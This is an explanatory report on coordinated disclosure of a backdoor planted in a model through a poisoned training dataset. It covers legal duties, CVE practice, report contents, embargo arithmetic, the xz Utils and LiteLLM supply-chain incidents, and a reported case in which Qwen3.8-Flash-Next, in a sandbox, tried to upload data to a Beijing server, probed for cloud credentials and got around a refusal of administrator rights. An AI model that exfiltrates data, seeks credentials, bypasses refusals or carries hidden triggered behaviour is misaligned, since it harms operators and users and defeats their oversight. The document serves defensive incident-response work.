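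If a report concerns many organisations, or a maintainer doesn't answer, the company can ask CERT/CC or a national cybersecurity agency to coordinate. A coordinator can reach competitors who might ignore a message from the company and press everyone to keep to the same disclosure date.

### Article 13(6), the CISA playbook and flaw reports

European law will make part of this practice mandatory from 11 December 2027. Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including volunteers who maintain open-source code. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. The paragraph sets no deadline in hours or days.

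The Act's duty to warn applies to the invented company only if the hosted model counts as part of a product, such as the phone app. The Act defines a component as software or hardware meant for integration into an electronic system. A chat template or a serving library fits that definition. Model weights might too, if a regulator accepts them as software, but a training dataset is a poor fit because the finished product doesn't contain it. The company might therefore have a legal duty to warn the maker of its template but not the maintainers of the poisoned data. It has the same practical reasons to warn both.

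The main guidance in the United States is the voluntary *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published in January 2025. It explains how AI developers and the organisations that use their systems can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and lists the details worth including. Senders can use the Traffic Light Protocol, colour labels that limit who may see a message. Red restricts it to the named recipients, amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green allows sharing across the wider security community, and clear means anyone may publish it. A company could label the trigger red and the rest of its report green.

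*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It proposes that AI companies accept reports of every kind of flaw, including ones that no security team would call a vulnerability, and promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith. It also proposes a standard report form and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern, because one flaw often affects models from several companies.

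A centre like that would suit a report of the poisoned dataset, since the company cannot know everyone who trained on it. But the centre would also hold working triggers for models that people are still using, so an intruder would find a collection of ready-made attacks. It would need to store the triggers separately from the rest of each report and delete them once they are public.

### Identifiers and advisories for model weights

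Software teams refer to a known flaw by its CVE identifier, a number that appears in advisories and scanning tools. Under rules in force since 2024, the organisations that assign these numbers may not decide whether to assign one solely on the type of technology, such as AI. An older entry, CVE-2019-20634, concerns a Proofpoint email filter whose scores allowed outsiders to build a copy of its machine-learning model. Planted flaws can qualify as well as accidental ones, as with CVE-2024-3094, the backdoor in the compression tool xz Utils.

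Weights can therefore receive an identifier in principle, though the rules require a security weakness in a product. A backdoor that makes an agent upload credentials clearly qualifies. One that makes an assistant write insecure code is harder to classify, because the weakness ends up in the customer's website, and one that recommends a certain brand would probably not qualify. The poisoned dataset may not count as a product at all. The company should still apply early, because an organisation that assigns identifiers can reserve one before anything is public.

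The alternatives are incomplete. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and shows the results beside them, but the scans look for code that would run on the user's computer and cannot detect behaviour stored in the weights. The public OSV database lists malicious versions of Python and JavaScript packages in a machine-readable format, but an operator cannot count on an equivalent for models or datasets. In practice the company would ask the hub to put a warning on the dataset's page and would publish the hashes itself. It should not post the trigger in the page's discussion section, which anyone can read.

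### What to put in the report

The recipients may never have dealt with a backdoor, and some will suspect the company of blaming them for its own mistake. The report should let them check the claim without trusting the company. The right-hand column below uses the invented results from the case where the dataset was the likely source.

| Item | What the company would send |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Hashes of the dataset files, base model, chat template and affected weights |
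| Versions | The exact revision of the dataset, the date of download and the numbers of the suspicious rows |
| Reproduction steps | The 50 pairs of prompts, the settings, the software versions and the type of chip |
| Measured rates | 40 of 50 answers flawed with the trigger in the live version, 39 of 50 in its predecessor, 0 of 50 in the base model, and none in the controls |
| Confidence | Near certainty that the phrase causes the flaw; good but indirect evidence that the dataset planted it |
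| Not tested | Other triggers, older revisions of the dataset, other base models, compressed copies |

The evidence against the dataset is indirect because the company has only shown that training without it gives a clean model. The company can test the dataset directly by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on it alone and checking whether the backdoor appears. If it does, the company can remove the suspicious rows and train again. If the backdoor is then gone, the maintainers know which examples to delete. The company shouldn't delay the first report for these experiments, since it can send the results later.

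Without the list of untested items, someone with a compressed copy might take "0 of 50 in the base model" to mean that their own version has no backdoor.

The report should demonstrate the backdoor with artificial prompts rather than real conversations, because users never agreed to share their conversations with a dataset's maintainers. The trigger should go in a separate encrypted file so that people can forward the rest freely.

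### Cohere's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes how a competitor's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to Beijing from a closed test environment. Fogel and colleagues had planted backdoors in the same model for their memory experiments, but only in their own copies.

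Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere was running Qwen3.8 on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job, and had asked it for a rule that detects malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked.

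The sandbox had no route to the internet, so nothing left it. Cohere wrote that on an ordinary developer's laptop, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed".

Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests and calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. That projection is uncertain. If the rate comes from a single event in slightly more than 100,000 calls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, or from two or three attempts a week to more than 500. Cohere also ran the same prompt again and got a normal detection rule, but at such a low rate one clean run would be expected whatever the cause.

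### How Cohere looked for the trigger

To get more examples, Cohere began Qwen's answer with the start of the network command and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Constantin reports that in 23 to 36 percent of the hundreds of completions sampled, the model tried to contact 169.254.169.254, the address where servers on the big cloud platforms fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its sandbox had no live keys to return.

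Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common of these belonged to an Alibaba file proxy. In a separate offline test, the model was refused administrator rights and got around the refusal with a Linux trick.

Critics objected that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour. Their objection is easier to see with the rate split in two:

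rate of upload attempts = how often the model starts such a command unasked × how often it then adds a suspicious address

Prefilling measures only the last factor, how often the model finishes the command badly once it is started. A model that does so 23 percent of the time is still harmless in this respect if it never starts the command itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere answered that the original attempt happened without any prefilling. The first factor, how often the model starts the command, is therefore above zero, but the prefilled tests can't measure it.

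### Whether the behaviour was a backdoor

Nobody has established that the model contains a backdoor. Cohere could not tell whether the model's attempt to reach a server in China was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. They reasoned that Alibaba probably trained the model as an agent in thousands of practice environments. If many of those stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default.

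Both explanations predict an Alibaba server, so the Beijing address is weak evidence about intent. A fixed destination or a reliable trigger would have been stronger evidence. Cohere found no trigger phrase that reproduced the full sequence.

The security company Check Point tested the destination by replaying the moment of the upload 64 times, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (29 October 2026). Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the destinations varied. An attacker would normally want all the stolen files sent to a server they control, so the variation favours the training explanation. It doesn't rule out a rare second behaviour, because something that happens in fewer than about 5 percent of replays could easily be missing from 64 of them.

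After developers asked for its evidence, Cohere released the raw traces (step-by-step records of what the model did) and a script for reproducing the tests. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic read the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its aims.

### Three days from event to publication

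The incident began on Friday 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, and Cohere published on Monday 26 October. It is not clear whether Cohere contacted Alibaba before publishing. The first reports contain no reply from Alibaba, and CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* says the company was not available outside business hours. Even if Alibaba had a warning, three days over a weekend left it little time to look for the cause.

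There is a decent case for moving that fast. Operators could protect themselves without Alibaba's help by cutting the model off from the internet, and Alibaba could not have recalled the copies already in use. According to a Hugging Face report cited by Cohere, Chinese models made up 41 percent of the platform's downloads in the year before March 2026. Hugging Face also counted more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, though only some of them can come from this version.

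The weak point was that the traces came out after the post. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* describes early fears of corporate espionage, which researchers soon challenged. If the traces had come out with the post, outsiders could have done their checks before those fears spread.

Cohere also had something to gain, because it sells models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative and promoted them in its post. The test came from a new security business that Cohere was setting up as part of an acquisition. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and Cohere asked governments in its post whether such restrictions cover models on their own computers. The logs could still be accurate, but Cohere's interests are a reason to hand them over at the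 start, as the invented company should if its base model comes from a competitor.

### xz Utils: when the maintainer is the suspect

Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a small set of compression tools. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on a server through its remote login service. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a maintainer of the project.

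Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. Someone with a maintainer's access had evidently planted it, so he did not report it to the project. He wrote privately to Debian, one of the affected Linux distributions, and then to a closed mailing list for the security teams of the others. On 29 March, a day after warning that list, he published a full technical account.

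The short private period gave the distributions time to start removing the poisoned versions. Debian put the older code back under a version number that looked newer, because its update system would not otherwise have replaced version 5.6.1 with 5.4.5. An operator whose customers install models through automatic updates could have the same problem.

Luck played a large part. The backdoored versions had been out for about five weeks and had mostly reached test editions and fast-moving distributions, so few production servers had them. GitHub made the investigation harder by suspending the project's pages soon after the disclosure, and researchers temporarily lost the most convenient view of the project's history. A hub that takes down a poisoned dataset should first save a copy that investigators can read.

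Even so, in August 2025 the security company Binarly found that 35 images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made software environments, still contained the backdoor.

### LiteLLM: when an attacker controls the project's accounts

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use models from many AI companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions to PyPI, the main site for Python packages. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. The poisoned versions searched the user's machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

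Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed the malware because a mistake in it overloaded his computer. He reported it to PyPI, and FutureSearch published a warning the same day. PyPI blocked the package about 46 minutes after the first poisoned upload. McMahon's colleague Daniel Hnyk used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads of the two versions in that time. Many of those downloads would have come from automated systems, so the number of people affected is unknown.

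The honest maintainers were hard to reach through their own project. Someone controlling a maintainer's account closed the public report on GitHub, and meaningless comments buried the discussion. The company should therefore avoid any channel that the suspected account can read or delete, and contact maintainers through a route that doesn't depend on the hub.

| | xz Utils, 2024 | LiteLLM, 2026 |
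|---|---|---|
| Who planted the code | A trusted maintainer | Outsiders with stolen credentials |
| Who heard first | Linux distributions | The package site |
| Time from private report to public warning | About a day after the wider private warning | The same day |
| How long the poisoned version was available | About five weeks | About 46 minutes |
| What helped | Few production systems had it | One site could block it for everyone |

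Both cases are easier to handle than a poisoned dataset. A distribution can replace a bad file, a package site can block it, and programmers can read the malicious code. Once someone has trained a model on poisoned data, deleting the data does not remove the backdoor from the weights.

### Publishing immediately or after an embargo

An embargo is an agreed period in which those who know about a flaw keep it private. It works best if a small group can fix the problem for most users. That was nearly true of xz Utils, where a handful of distributions supplied the affected systems. If the flaw is in a public dataset, the company can reach the hub and a few large operators, but everyone else learns of the danger only when the embargo ends.

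The company also has to consider what a stranger could do with the trigger phrase. If the backdoor removes the model's refusals, anyone who knows the phrase can type it and ask for something dangerous. If the backdoor inserts security flaws into code, the phrase harms only the person who receives the code, so a stranger would have to get another person's assistant to read it, for example by hiding it in the documentation of a programming library that agents use.

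A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on this risk. Suppose other operators' models produce a total of 1,000 activations a day. The large operators, which handle 60 percent of the traffic, act within two days if someone warns them privately and gives them the trigger. After a public announcement that includes the trigger, every operator still exposed acts on the third day. Until then, strangers multiply the remaining activations by either two or ten by using the trigger.

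| Approach | Total activations if misuse doubles them | If misuse multiplies them by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Seven-day embargo, then publish everything | 6,400 | 16,000 |
| Publish a warning without the trigger, and give the trigger to large operators privately | 3,600 | 3,600 |

In the embargo row, 4,000 activations occur in the first week (two days at 1,000 and five at 400), and the rest occur during three more days of misuse among the smaller operators. In the last row, the smaller operators get six days instead of three, because they cannot test for a trigger they don't have.

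All the inputs are guesses, but the comparison makes the disagreement easier to follow. The embargo has no benefit if a published trigger would attract little misuse, but if it would attract a lot, even a week of private work nearly halves the damage. The option in the last row is best only if the trigger stays secret and the small operators act on a warning they can't verify. If the trigger leaked after two days and the small operators took three more days to respond, the total at the higher rate of misuse would be 14,000, not much better than with the embargo.

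If the company suspects the maintainers, warning them privately is risky because they could delete the dataset's history, upload an altered version or warn the attacker. Publishing first is also a poor choice, because an honest maintainer whose account was stolen would learn of the problem from the news. The company can instead ask the hub to preserve the dataset's history and freeze changes, then contact the maintainers.

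The usual 45 days would be far too long here. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would lose most or all of the records from before the warning and could no longer count its own affected users. Operators can avoid that loss if they are warned now to stop deleting logs, even if the warning leaves out the trigger.

### Releasing the trigger in stages

The company can release the warning and the trigger separately, each when it does the most good. This works only if the warning is useful without the trigger. A warning about the poisoned dataset is useful because an operator that knows which revision is affected can check its training records and roll back to a model version that predates the data. The operator can search its logs for the trigger later.

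| Day | Who learns | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hub's security team and a coordinator such as CERT/CC; the maintainers, once the hub has frozen the dataset | The full report, including the trigger |
| 1 | Large operators known to use the dataset, the base model's developer, and business customers that hold the only copies of their logs | The trigger and its variants, under a restriction on sharing |
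| 1 | Everyone | The affected revisions, hashes, hidden behaviour and dates, with advice to keep logs and restore a clean version |
| 14 | Everyone | The trigger, its variants and the test prompts |

Two weeks is a judgement call, and the trigger is unlikely to stay secret much longer than that. The poisoned dataset contains it, so anyone who kept a copy can look for an odd phrase that recurs beside the flawed code. Those with only a poisoned model could try Microsoft's scanner. If someone posts the trigger or a new wave of attacks begins, the company should publish its own list immediately, because secrecy would then mainly hinder defenders.

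Publishing a hash of the trigger would let operators search their logs for it, but might not keep it secret. Operators would hash each short stretch of text in their logs and look for a match. A phrase of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 3 × 10^25 possibilities, too many to guess. However, an attacker with the dataset could hash every phrase in it and find the trigger in minutes, and a trigger made of one ordinary word could be guessed just as quickly. The hash would also miss every variant of the trigger, and variants accounted for most of the activations in the earlier example.

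A testing service is slower but reveals less about the trigger. The coordinator could send test prompts, some containing the trigger, to the model of an operator that has not received it, and tell the operator only the activation rate. The operator would have to keep those prompts out of its logs or agree not to read them. This is hard to enforce, so the service suits organisations the coordinator already knows.

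Some people will never see the warning and will keep running a poisoned copy for years, as the leftover Docker images suggest. Publishing the trigger exposes them to a little more misuse, but withholding it forever would leave them and anyone who inherits their models with no simple way to test for the backdoor, while the attacker could keep using it.
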